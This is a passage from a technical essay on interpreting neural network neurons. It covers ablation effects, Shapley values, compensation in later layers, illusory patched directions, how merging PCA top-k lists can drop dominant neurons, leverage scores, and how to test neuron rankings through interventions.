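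Larger removals provide better evidence. Zeroing the logical units in all 12 layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from zeroing them one layer at a time add up to only about 3.5. The layers must therefore partly compensate for one another, or the damage must build up across layers, as Salfati saw when he replaced several blocks in a row. We can't infer from either explanation how often two individual neurons form an OR gate.

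### Dividing a joint effect between neurons

The Shapley value is one way to divide credit between neurons A and B when removing both has an effect of 1 but removing either alone has none. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. To calculate it, we remove the neurons one after another, note how much each removal adds to the effect, and average each neuron's additions over every possible order.

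We can remove the OR gate's two neurons in either order. If we remove A first, removing A adds 0 to the effect and then removing B adds 1. Reversing the order swaps these numbers. Averaging over both orders gives each neuron a Shapley value of ½, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 1. Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, while the effects of single ablations generally don't.

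The AND gate also gives each neuron ½. Removing the first neuron has an effect of 1 and removing the second has no further effect, but the average over both orders is the same. A Shapley value can therefore divide a joint effect fairly without showing whether either neuron could be removed safely, so the single and joint effects are worth reporting alongside it.

If A and B always have the same activation, PCA gives each an L2 share of 50%, which matches their Shapley values of ½. This match is a coincidence, because doubling B's scale, as in the earlier rescaling example, would change the L2 shares to 20% and 80% but leave both Shapley values at ½.

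The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. Calculating exact Shapley values requires measuring the effect of every subset of neurons, which means 4,096 measurements for 12 neurons. For the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small, the number of subsets has more than 900 digits, so researchers have to sample orderings of the neurons or study a small group.

Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons to test additivity, but didn't compute Shapley values. For the capital questions, the effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' single effects (R² = 0.99, slope 1.00). When effects add up like this, a neuron's Shapley value equals its single-ablation effect. Ablating the group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten questions that Yavuz had not used to select it. So a group's effect can beat a random control, be additive and transfer to new inputs even when the group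 carries no detectable information about any particular question.

Yavuz's other experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character, then did the same for 19 other topics, keeping only the questions that each model could answer:

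| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the intermediate answer overtook the right one | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Same, with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Slope of subset effects against summed single effects | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Effect on the margin, own question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Effect on the margin, other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

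An effect above 100% means that the model now scores the intermediate answer higher. The groups worked much better on their own questions than on others, and the ranking of subsets was almost the same for rephrasings of the same question. These results are better evidence of specific content than those from the capital questions. But patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect is general disruption.

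The slopes below 1 mean that intervening on a subset of neurons had a smaller effect than the sum of their single effects, as in the AND gate, so single interventions tended to overstate these neurons' contributions. But Yavuz selected neurons with large single effects or large gradient estimates, and the neurons in an OR gate have neither, so the experiment couldn't have found the kind of redundancy that makes single ablations most misleading.

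Changing the preferred answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could also change it.

Such alternatives can arise without an OR gate. Suppose the margin is 1.5 and patching each of four neurons independently lowers it by 1. Patching one neuron doesn't change the answer, but patching any two does, so the four neurons can be split into two separate pairs that each work. This fits Yavuz's finding that alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is tentative.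 In the example, at least, measuring the margin rather than the final answer would reveal each neuron's effect.

### Compensation in later layers

In an OR gate, B is already on before we remove A, but later parts of a network can also change what they do in response to an ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect.

Researchers studied a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely next token. They then ablated one layer by replacing its activations with those from other prompts, and recorded the direct effects again. In their examples, ablating one attention layer increased the direct effect of a later attention layer. Late MLPs, which often lower that logit, also lowered it less.

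At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If one of these layers had contributed 10 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 3. The total effect would accurately describe the damaged network, but it would greatly understate the layer's contribution in the intact one.

Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, had been suggested as a cause of this compensation, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, which is a far larger change than removing one neuron, so their result shows that compensation is possible but not that it hides the effect of a typical neuron.

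A later method, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), tests for backups directly. It ablates a unit once in the intact model and once after removing a primary set of units, then scores the unit by how much its effect grows. If removing a unit has an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 4 after the primary set is gone, its score is 3.9. An irrelevant unit has little effect both times, so its score is close to zero.

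A unit can score high without changing its behaviour. In the OR gate, B's effect is 0 while A is present and 1 after A is removed, but B's activation stays the same. Distinguishing compensation from ordinary redundancy also requires checking whether B's activation or direct effect changes when A is removed.

### Directions the network does not use

An intervention can also make an unused part of a network look important. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when researchers patch a direction instead of a neuron. This patch replaces the activation's component along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

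A simple example is a layer with two coordinates, where the output depends only on the second. The activations are (2, 0) on prompt 1 and (0, 0) on prompt 2. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected, because it differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output. They call the second dormant, since it could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. The output is 0 on both prompts, and patching the whole activation from one to the other changes nothing.

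Suppose we now patch from prompt 1 into prompt 2 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The scores are √2 and 0, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. The patch changes the dormant coordinate because the prompts differ in the disconnected one. A researcher who tested only the diagonal might conclude that it carries the difference between the prompts.

MLP layers have many disconnected directions, which have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, W₂ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 stream coordinates, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and it seemed to encode the position of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

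Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under the definition, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found resulted from how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

The first objection has some merit. Because there are so many disconnected directions, the difference between two prompts' activations will usually have a large disconnected part even if the layer does carry the feature. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and (0, 0), and the output is again the second coordinate. Patching along (0.6, 0.8) raises the output by 4, exactly as patching the whole activation does. Removing the direction's disconnected part leaves (0, 1), and patching along that still raises the output by 4. In the earlier example, removing the disconnected part of the diagonal also leaves (0, 1),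 but patching along it does not change the output. A disconnected part alone therefore does not show that a direction is illusory.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested the role of training in newer models by comparing patching along learned directions with patching the whole activation, which involves no training. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the diagonal example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers the output by 1, which cancels the rise of 1 and gives the correct total of 0.

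Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B to switch the model's verdict on a film review. Patching that direction just before the output moved the relevant log odds three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. This supports Wu and colleagues' emphasis on training, but it also means a large effect from a learned direction is poor evidence that the network normally uses that direction.

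Single neurons are also perpendicular parts of a layer, so one neuron can have a larger effect than the whole layer, even without any training. In the earlier steering example, neuron A contributed 0.8 to a total of 0.2. Such an effect is real, but other neurons normally offset most of it.

### What a null result allows

If replacing a neuron's activation with its mean barely changes the loss, the model didn't need the neuron's variation around that mean to keep its average loss on the tested inputs, as long as the rest of the network was free to respond. This is useful if the aim is to remove the neuron without harming the model. But the neuron may still carry information, the intact model may still use it, and its L2 share may still be correct.

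Removing a neuron may also have an effect too small for the test to detect. In Yavuz's two-step experiment, rounding error alone could shift a measured effect by 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model, which could hide the effect of a weak neuron. Averaging can hide strong effects as well. An average rise in loss of 0.001 nats per token could mean a negligible effect on every token, or a rise of 1 nat on one token in a thousand. If the neuron is most active on those tokens, it may matter a great deal for what the researcher is studying.

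## How does merging top-k lists hide a neuron that dominates one component?

PCA gives one top-k list per component, so a researcher who wants a single list for a layer has to merge them. Many merge rules favour neurons that appear in several lists, and these rules can drop a neuron that supplies most of one component. Some important neurons are therefore never ablated.

### One example, five merge rules

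Suppose we keep five components. Call one neuron A and eight others B1 to B8 (they have nothing to do with the A and B of earlier examples). They have these loadings:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Loading of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Loading of each B neuron | ±0.35 | ±0.35 | ±0.35 | 0 | ±0.35 |
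| Squared length left over | 2% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 2% |

For any two of components 1, 2, 3 and 5, four of the B neurons have loadings with the same sign on both, and four have loadings with opposite signs. The products of the loadings therefore cancel, which keeps the components orthogonal. A thousand background neurons split the remaining length equally, so each has at most about 0.02% of any component.

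The top-8 lists for components 1, 2, 3 and 5 contain the same eight B neurons. In the list for component 4, A ranks first with a share of 81%, followed by seven background neurons with shares near zero.

Here are five ways to merge the lists:

| Merge rule | A | Each B neuron | A's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute loading | 0.18 | 0.28 | 9th |
| Number of top-8 lists it appears in | 1 | 4 | Tied for 9th |
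| Variance-weighted share (each share times the component's variance, added up) | 0.97 | 2.30 | 9th |
| Leverage score (sum of the shares) | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1st |
| Largest share | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1st |

A merged top 8 leaves out neuron A under the first three rules. Suppose that some behaviour depends only on component 4, and that the condition for shares to equal effects holds. Neuron A then accounts for 81% of the effect of steering along that component. The eight neurons in the merged list have no effect on the behaviour, because the output's gradient with respect to each of them is zero. A researcher who ablated all eight would see no change, and might conclude that the behaviour doesn't depend on this layer.

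A list of nine would have included A under two of these rules. But a real layer has thousands of neurons, and hundreds of them could be like the B neurons, so lengthening the list a little is not a reliable solution.

Averaging absolute loadings and averaging shares rank A differently only because shares use squared loadings, and squaring gives more weight to one large loading than to several moderate ones. If we raise the absolute loadings to a power before adding them, the B neurons rank ahead at a power of 1 (1.40 against 0.90), A ranks ahead at a power of 2, and the order changes at a power of about 1.5. At very high powers, only the largest loading matters.

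The variance-weighted share has a different problem. Each term in the sum is the part of the neuron's own variance that lies along one component, so adding the terms for every component gives the neuron's total variance, which can be calculated without PCA. With only the leading components, the sum is the neuron's variance within the space they span. This sum is reasonable for finding the neurons that vary most, but it gives little information about which neurons make up a particular component. In the example, A would match the B neurons only if component 4 had a variance of about 2.8 instead of 1.2.

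### Keeping something from every list

One way to keep A in the merged list is to take the union of the lists. The union of the five top-8 lists has 16 neurons, namely A, the eight B neurons and seven background neurons. The background neurons are included only because k is fixed, so every list has the same length. It would be better to take the fewest neurons that reach, say, 80% of each component's squared length, which is one neuron for component 4 and seven for each of the others.

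A union gets longer as components are added, so researchers often cap it. Griffiths and Musolesi capped theirs at 20 neurons per layer, which four lists of five neurons would fill if they didn't overlap. The cap could then remove the dominant neuron of a fifth component. They sensibly chose components whose scores differed between roles, using a strict statistical test (p < 0.0001). The test doesn't show that the model uses a component, but it keeps high-variance components unrelated to roles from filling the list.

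If the merged list has to be short, it can be filled by taking the top neuron from each list in turn, then the second from each, and so on. This "round-robin" rule would put A fourth. Engineers who build text classifiers use the same idea to choose which words to look at, because topics with many telltale words would otherwise crowd out the words that identify harder topics.

Pooling test results can also hide an effect on a rare category of question. Removing the time neurons from Griffiths and Musolesi's largest model lowered its score on time questions by 4.9 points but raised its overall score by 1.0 point. Time questions made up about 8% of the test, so the fall took only about 0.4 points off the overall score, and gains on other questions outweighed it.

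### Leverage scores

Statisticians developed leverage scores for regression, where a data point with high leverage has a strong influence on the fitted line, as *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* (2011) explains. *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage* (2011) defines them as the diagonal entries of the matrix that projects onto a subspace, and any set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the subspace gives the same values. When the subspace is the one spanned by the retained components, neuron i's diagonal entry is

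ℓᵢ = vᵢ₁² + vᵢ₂² + … + vᵢₖ²

where vᵢ₁ is its loading on the first component and k here is the number of components retained.

This number has a useful meaning for neurons. It is the largest L2 share that the neuron has in any direction within the retained subspace, including directions that aren't components. To prove this, write a unit vector u in the subspace as a mixture of the components with coefficients c₁ to cₖ. The components are orthogonal and have length one, so the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The neuron's loading on u is

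uᵢ = c₁vᵢ₁ + c₂vᵢ₂ + … + cₖvᵢₖ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most the sum of the squared coefficients times the sum of the squared loadings:

uᵢ² ≤ (c₁² + … + cₖ²)(vᵢ₁² + … + vᵢₖ²) = 1 × ℓᵢ

So no direction gives the neuron a share above ℓᵢ. If we choose coefficients proportional to the neuron's own loadings, by dividing each loading by √ℓᵢ, the loading on u is ℓᵢ/√ℓᵢ = √ℓᵢ, and the share is exactly ℓᵢ. (If ℓᵢ is zero, the neuron has no share in any direction.)

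The best direction for A is component 4 itself. For B1, whose leverage score is 0.49, it is an equal mixture of the other four components, each with a coefficient of ½ or −½ to match the sign of B1's loading. B1's loading on this mixture is 4 × ½ × 0.35 = 0.70, so its share is 49%, although its share of any single component is at most 12%. Someone reading the five lists would not notice this, but B1 could matter a great deal if a model used that mixture.

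A low leverage score can therefore rule out dominance. A neuron with a score of 0.05 supplies at most 5% of the squared length of any direction in the subspace, so there is no need to check the directions one by one.

*Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* describes two extreme cases of leverage scores. Every row gets the same score if the basis vectors come from a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s with perpendicular columns, while a few rows score 1 and the rest score 0 if the vectors come from the identity matrix. In the example, the B neurons follow the Hadamard pattern and A is close to the identity pattern.

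Researchers already use leverage scores to select columns from a data matrix, which is the same as selecting neurons if each column contains one neuron's activations. *CUR from a Sparse Optimization Viewpoint* (2010) describes a method that divides the scores by the number of components so that they add up to 1, then uses them as probabilities for drawing columns at random. In our example, each draw would have a 16% chance of picking A and a 10% chance of picking any given B neuron. Eight independent draws would include A about 76% of the time. The method is meant to reproduce the data with few columns, so missing one neuron matters less than it would in a search for causes.

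### How many components to keep

Leverage scores depend heavily on how many components we keep. If we keep the first three, A scores 0 and each B neuron scores 0.37. If we also keep the fourth, A scores 0.81 and each B neuron stays at 0.37. A common rule of thumb is to keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance. In our example, the first three explain 18 of the 20 units of variance, so this rule would discard component 4, and A with it, before any merging.

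Keeping every component doesn't help either, because every neuron then has a leverage score of exactly 1 and the scores can't rank them. The full table of loadings has as many components as neurons, and its columns are perpendicular unit vectors, so each neuron's row also has length one.

The B neurons can overtake A again if more components have the B pattern. With seven such components instead of four, each B neuron would score 7 × 0.1225 = 0.86, and A would drop back to ninth place. The leverage score penalises specialised neurons much less than the mean absolute loading does, but it still adds up contributions from many components. Ranking by largest share would keep A in first place because it doesn't add up contributions.

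### Near-equal variances

The weakness of the largest share is that it depends on which directions PCA returns. Suppose we rotate components 4 and 5 by 45 degrees, replacing them with

(v₄ + v₅)/√2 and (v₄ − v₅)/√2

A's loading on each new direction is 0.90/√2 = 0.64, so its share falls from 81% of one direction to 40.5% of each of the two new ones. Its leverage score is still 0.81, because the two directions span the same space as before.

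With exactly equal variances, as we saw earlier, PCA could return either pair. When the variances are close but not equal, sampling error has a similar effect. For n independent samples from a normal distribution, the typical angle of error between two components is roughly

√(λ₄λ₅/n) / (λ₄ − λ₅)

in radians. With variances of 1.2 and 0.8 and 1,000 samples, this is about 4 degrees, which hardly changes A's share. With variances of 1.01 and 0.99, the formula gives about 90 degrees. It is not accurate for angles that large, but it tells us that the individual directions are essentially arbitrary. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so real activations probably contain less information than the number of tokens suggests.

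A would still rank first after the 45-degree rotation, since no B neuron has a share above 12%. But if A's component were mixed evenly with six others of similar variance, A's largest share would be 0.81/7, or 11.6%, and the B neurons would rank above it. This could easily happen, because later components often have similar variances.

Leverage scores avoid this problem only if the researcher keeps the whole group of components with similar variances. Suppose components 4 and 5 have been mixed by 45 degrees and the researcher keeps only the first four components. A's score is then 0.405. Each B neuron gets 0.3675 from the first three components and 0.061 from the fourth, about 0.43 in total, so A falls to ninth. It is therefore better to cut at a clear gap in the variances and to check whether the ranking changes when PCA is rerun on different halves of the data.

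### Dominating a component that does nothing

The last two rules put A first whether or not component 4 affects the output. They can also favour a neuron just because it is unlike the others. A neuron that is uncorrelated with the rest of the layer gets a component to itself, like neuron C earlier, and has a leverage score of 1 if that component is kept. Such a neuron may have an unusual function, or it may vary at random and go unused by later layers. In the residual stream, a coordinate with massive activations can rank first in the same way.

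One improvement is to weight each share by its component's measured effect on the output. If only component 4 affects the output, A correctly scores 0.81 and the B neurons score 0. If two or more components do, though, the signs of the loadings also matter, and the shares omit them.

Suppose the output is the sum of the scores on components 1 and 2. Four of the B neurons have loadings of the same sign on both components, so the output's gradient with respect to each is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70, or −0.70 if both loadings are negative. The other four have loadings of opposite signs, so their gradient is zero and changing any one of them has no effect on the output. Yet all eight have the same shares on every component, and every rule in the table gives them the same score. No rule that merges shares or absolute loadings could separate these two groups.

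In this case the behaviour depends on one direction, (v₁ + v₂)/√2, so there is no need to merge lists. Each of the four active neurons has a share of about 24.5% in that direction. When a researcher knows which direction a behaviour depends on, the shares in that direction are more useful than any merged ranking of components.

### When agreement is the right aim

Rules that reward agreement were developed for a different problem. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods of ranking neurons for a concept, such as a part of speech, in BERT and two similar models. Nobody knows the true list of neurons for a concept, so they scored each method by how well it agreed with the others.

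Their NeuronVote score adapts the Borda count, a voting system in which a candidate gets more points for a higher place on each ballot. In each method's list of its top s neurons, the first neuron gets s points, the second gets s − 1, and so on. Summing the points from every method except the one being tested gives a combined list. The tested method's score is the intersection over union of its list and the combined one, meaning the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten with six neurons in common contain 14 different neurons, so the score is 6/14, or 0.43.

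A method called Probeless had the highest average score for BERT, 0.53, even though it only subtracts a neuron's average activation on other words from its average on words with the concept. A method that fits a multivariate normal distribution scored 0.17, and random lists scored 0.02.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can mislead, because a group of methods that produce nearly identical lists can form a "lobby" and outvote the others. A method that discovers completely different neurons will also score badly, though they think this second problem is more theoretical than practical if the methods are diverse enough. But three of their six methods train the same kind of linear classifier and differ only in how they penalise large weights. Two of these shared up to 64% of their top neurons, and Probeless agreed most with those two. All six methods use only recorded activations,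 so their agreement can't show what would happen if someone changed a neuron.

Still, agreement is a sensible aim here because every method is meant to find the same thing. If the methods make different errors, the neurons that their lists share are more likely to be correct choices. The same reasoning applies to lists for one component from several samples of text.

The lists for different principal components measure different things, and the same neuron cannot dominate several components because its shares over all of them add up to 1. A's share of 81% in component 4 leaves at most 19% for all the others together. The larger a neuron's share in one component, the less is left for the rest, so a merging rule that rewards agreement between lists works against neurons that dominate one component.

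A Borda count gives the same result. A gets eight points for its first place, while the B neurons average 4.5 points in each of four lists, or 18 in total. If we used NeuronVote to score the components as though they were methods, component 4 would get zero because its list shares no neurons with the combined list from the other four. Its list would therefore look the least reliable, even though it contains the most dominant neuron.

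Stricter rules do even worse. No neuron appears in all five lists, so their intersection is empty. Ranking neurons by their smallest share puts the background neurons first, because they have a tiny share of every component, while A and the B neurons each have a share of zero in at least one.

### A test of merge rules on languages

No published experiment seems to have compared merge rules across principal components by intervening on the neurons that each rule selects. The closest test is across languages. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that help four models recognise emotions in speech. They scored every neuron separately in eight languages by how much more often it was active for its top emotion than for the second.

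They then merged the scores in different ways and selected the top 0.5% of neurons each time. One rule used each neuron's lowest score across the languages. Another pooled the raw activation counts from all eight languages. A third, CR-Fusion, took the average score minus 0.3 times the standard deviation across languages, so it penalised neurons whose scores varied.

To test the lists, they zeroed the neurons for one emotion and measured the fall in accuracy on that emotion, beyond the average fall from zeroing the neurons for other emotions. These are the results in percentage points, averaged over the eight languages and four new ones:

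| Model | Best list from one language | Lowest score | Pooled counts | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 13.7 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 17.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0 | −0.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

The lowest-score rule, which ranks a neuron highly only if it scores highly in every language, did worst in three of the four models. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the neurons instead of zeroing them, it did worst of the three rules in all four. Raising the CR-Fusion penalty above about 1 also made the results much worse, and at about 3 the neurons were hardly better than random ones.

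Zhao and colleagues explain this by matching each rule to an aim. The average score is the best guide if the neurons should work well on average in a new language, while the lowest score is more appropriate if they should work in the worst case. Their test measured average performance, so rules close to a plain average did better on it. A large penalty also removes neurons whose scores vary only because there was little data for some languages.

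CR-Fusion barely beats the best single language in MiniCPM and Qwen. Zhao and colleagues also chose the penalty of 0.3 after seeing how different values performed, which may make CR-Fusion look slightly better than it is, although picking the best of eight single languages afterwards also inflates the baseline. The more general result that requiring agreement across all languages hurts performance seems solid.

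Averaging may still be the wrong way to merge principal components, because the languages were eight attempts to find neurons for the same emotion, while the components are different directions. If we apply the CR-Fusion formula to the shares in our example, A has an average of 0.162 and a standard deviation of 0.324, for a score of 0.065. Each B neuron has an average of 0.098 and a standard deviation of 0.049, for a score of 0.083. A would rank first on the average alone, but any penalty above about 0.23 puts it behind all eight B neurons.

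They also found that the top lists from two languages usually had an overlap of less than 0.10, even though the scores behind them were positively correlated, by up to about 0.6 in MiniCPM. A neuron just below the cut-off in one language may be just above it in another. Any merge of top-k lists discards this information, which merging the full sets of scores would keep.

### What separate lists reveal

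*Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) ranks the coordinates of the residual stream by their average size, separately for each of 57 school and university subjects. In Gemma 2 2B, the top-ten lists for high school biology and high school mathematics share eight coordinates. A vote or an intersection would keep these eight and drop the four that appear in only one list.

But several of the shared coordinates mainly reflect the format of the test. In the biology examples, coordinate 1645 is most active on words such as "Answer" and "questions", and coordinate 1068 on words such as "the" and "is". Coordinate 535 reaches 932 on the marker at the start of the text but no more than about 15 on any other token, so it is probably in both lists because of a massive activation. Coordinate 334, which comes first in both lists, responds to the subject's name and to topic words in either subject.

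The more specific coordinates appear in only one list. Coordinate 2106 responds to biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and coordinate 1046 responds to numbers and mathematical symbols. A merged top eight would omit both coordinates.

Roh and colleagues tested whether each list is specific to its subject by setting single coordinates to zero. Zeroing the fifth coordinate on a subject's own list lowered accuracy on that subject by 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the fifth coordinate on another subject's list. For the tenth coordinates, the drops were 3.4 and 1.8 points. For the fifteenth, the gap was only 0.4 points, or about 12 of the 2,850 questions, which could be noise. The lists from other subjects often contain the same coordinates, so this comparison probably understates how much the subject-specific ones matter.

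In this study, larger coordinates tended to do more damage when removed. The 100 largest coordinates for a subject, out of 2,304, included 89% of the ten whose removal did the most damage. Random lists of 100 would include about 4%. However, these are coordinates of the residual stream, removed at every layer, and some are so large that zeroing them is an extreme change.

Separate lists of neurons can differ much more. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* built a circuit of neurons and attention heads for each of six emotions in Llama 3.2 3B. It ranked neurons by their activation multiplied by how far their output weights point along the emotion's direction, so the ranking reflects what a neuron writes to the residual stream as well as how active it is. The circuits for different emotions had an average overlap of 0.06 for neurons and 0.45 for heads. The paper concludes that emotions have their own neurons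 but share pathways through attention.

The part about neurons is convincing, but the part about heads is less so, because each layer has only 24 heads, compared with 8,192 neurons. If each circuit had about ten heads per layer, two random circuits would have an intersection over union of about 0.26. With ten neurons per layer instead, it would be about 0.0006. The overlap is therefore less than twice the chance level for heads and roughly 90 times the chance level for neurons, even though most of the neurons belong to only one of any two circuits.

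A vote across the six emotions would be almost useless for ranking these neurons, since most would get one vote and the few that several emotions share would rank highest. Adding activity to each emotion's own circuit made the model express the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases. For surprise, it succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 68% for an ordinary steering vector. This is good evidence that the separate circuits are useful, although the test combined neurons with attention heads and didn't compare the separate circuits with a merged one.

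Keeping the lists separate also lets researchers subtract one from another. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons for particular cultures and languages in Llama 3.1 8B, then separated the purely cultural neurons from those that were also language neurons. Ablating the purely cultural neurons raised perplexity on text about the culture by about 76% as much as ablating all the culture neurons. This comparison would not have been possible with a single ranking for culture and language combined.

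Separate lists are sometimes similar, and merging them then loses little. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) made lists for many grammatical phenomena and found especially high overlap among different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement. Ablating the top 0.5% of units for a phenomenon had an average effect of 5.3% on a grammar test, compared with 1.0% for random units. Ablating the top 5% had an average effect of 15.2%, compared with 12.7% for random units, so most of the damage from the longer lists would have occurred with randomly chosen units too.

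## How can a ranking of neurons be tested?

L2 shares come from recorded activations, so the way to find out whether the top-ranked neurons matter most is to change neurons and measure what happens. A researcher could do it like this:

1. Choose the output measure, the inputs and the intervention before measuring any effects.
2. Make a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each component, and fill it with signed loadings.
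3. Take candidates from each component separately, then add neurons with large gradient estimates and a random sample of the rest.
4. Intervene on the candidates one at a time and in groups, using inputs that played no part in choosing them.
5. Do the same to control neurons.
6. Report how well the shares predict the effects, with intervals.

### Setting up the test

The output measure needs to be able to change when a component is ablated. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored attention heads in four small models by how much ablating each one raised the loss on chosen tokens. The loss on the final answer was below 0.004 nats because the models had already stated the answer in their reasoning, which left almost no signal for scoring the heads. In two models, pruning heads by the final-answer scores gave accuracy 28 and 32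 points lower than pruning by scores from the reasoning itself.

The table should contain loadings rather than shares because squaring removes the signs. With the signs, a researcher can calculate a neuron's share of any mixture of the components, and can also move one neuron along a component v by adding αvᵢ to neuron i and leaving the others unchanged. This move changes the output by about αgᵢvᵢ, so it directly tests whether the shares in v predict each neuron's contribution to steering. Ablation is a less direct test because it also removes the neuron's movement along every other component.

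Taking candidates from each component keeps neurons that dominate only one component. The gradient estimates add neurons that have small shares but may have large effects. Yavuz similarly chose six neurons for their measured effects and the next six for their estimated effects, so that neurons with weak effects on their own could still be selected.

Combining candidates in this way can bias the measured correlation between share and effect. Suppose the two are unrelated across a layer, and we keep every neuron in the top 1% for either. Nearly all of these neurons will have a large share and an ordinary effect, or the reverse, so the two will look negatively related within the group. The rank correlation for the layer should therefore be computed from the random sample, not from the candidates.

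### Gradients and their cost

Measuring every neuron's effect takes one run per neuron and input, or about 7.4 million runs for the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small and 200 inputs. A gradient method estimates the effects of all the neurons with one forward and one backward pass per input. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so the estimates for 200 inputs take about as much compute as 600 runs. Measuring 200 candidate neurons on the same number of inputs would then take another 40,000 runs.

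Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that gradient estimates outperformed the other fast approximations they tried, but that two kinds of failure cause these estimates to miss important components. The paper proposes corrections and a way to bound the probability that something important is still missing. The random sample provides a simpler check. If none of 300 neurons drawn at random from outside the candidate list has an effect above some threshold, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the neurons outside the list do. In GPT-2 small, 1% is still more than 360 neurons, so this check can't rule out rare exceptions.

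The estimate also has to match the intervention. *FlyHack* (2026) scored the connections in a model of the fly's visual system. When the estimates used a replacement value of zero but the intervention used a mean, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.19 for one behaviour and 0.06 for another. When both used the mean, it rose to 0.88 and 0.86. The token positions must match too. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a neuron's highest score at any token, but zeroing the neuron at every token changes the output by roughly the sum of its scores. A neuron with scores of 0.5 and −0.4 at two tokens would get 0.5, although the sum is 0.1.

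Arora and colleagues found their circuits for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B by scoring every neuron with gradient attribution, averaging the scores over 300 sentence pairs and keeping the k highest-scoring neurons. Their best method, RelP, takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes some quantities at their values for the current input, such as the attention pattern and the number each normalisation divides by. This makes those steps linear, so one backward pass is enough. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points as Cheng and colleagues did, took ten passes and generally needed more neurons for the same result.

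They then tested each circuit in the original model, on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains after mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. If the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. Completeness is the same calculation after ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, so, confusingly, the best score is 0. With about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, both scores were nearly perfect. (The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two.)

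The OR gate from earlier shows why we need both measures. A circuit that contains only neuron A has a perfect faithfulness of 1, because A alone turns the output on. But its completeness is also 1, the worst score, because B keeps the output on after we ablate A.

These circuits are good evidence that gradients can find a small group of neurons that controls a simple behaviour. But faithfulness is measured for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the gradient ranks the neurons within it correctly. A researcher could test L2 shares the same way by building circuits of equal size from the share lists and from the gradient scores, then comparing their faithfulness.

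Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most of their 50 examples, scaling the activation of a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. They picked this neuron because it had the highest attribution score in its group, so its large effect is less surprising.

### Why selected neurons have large effects

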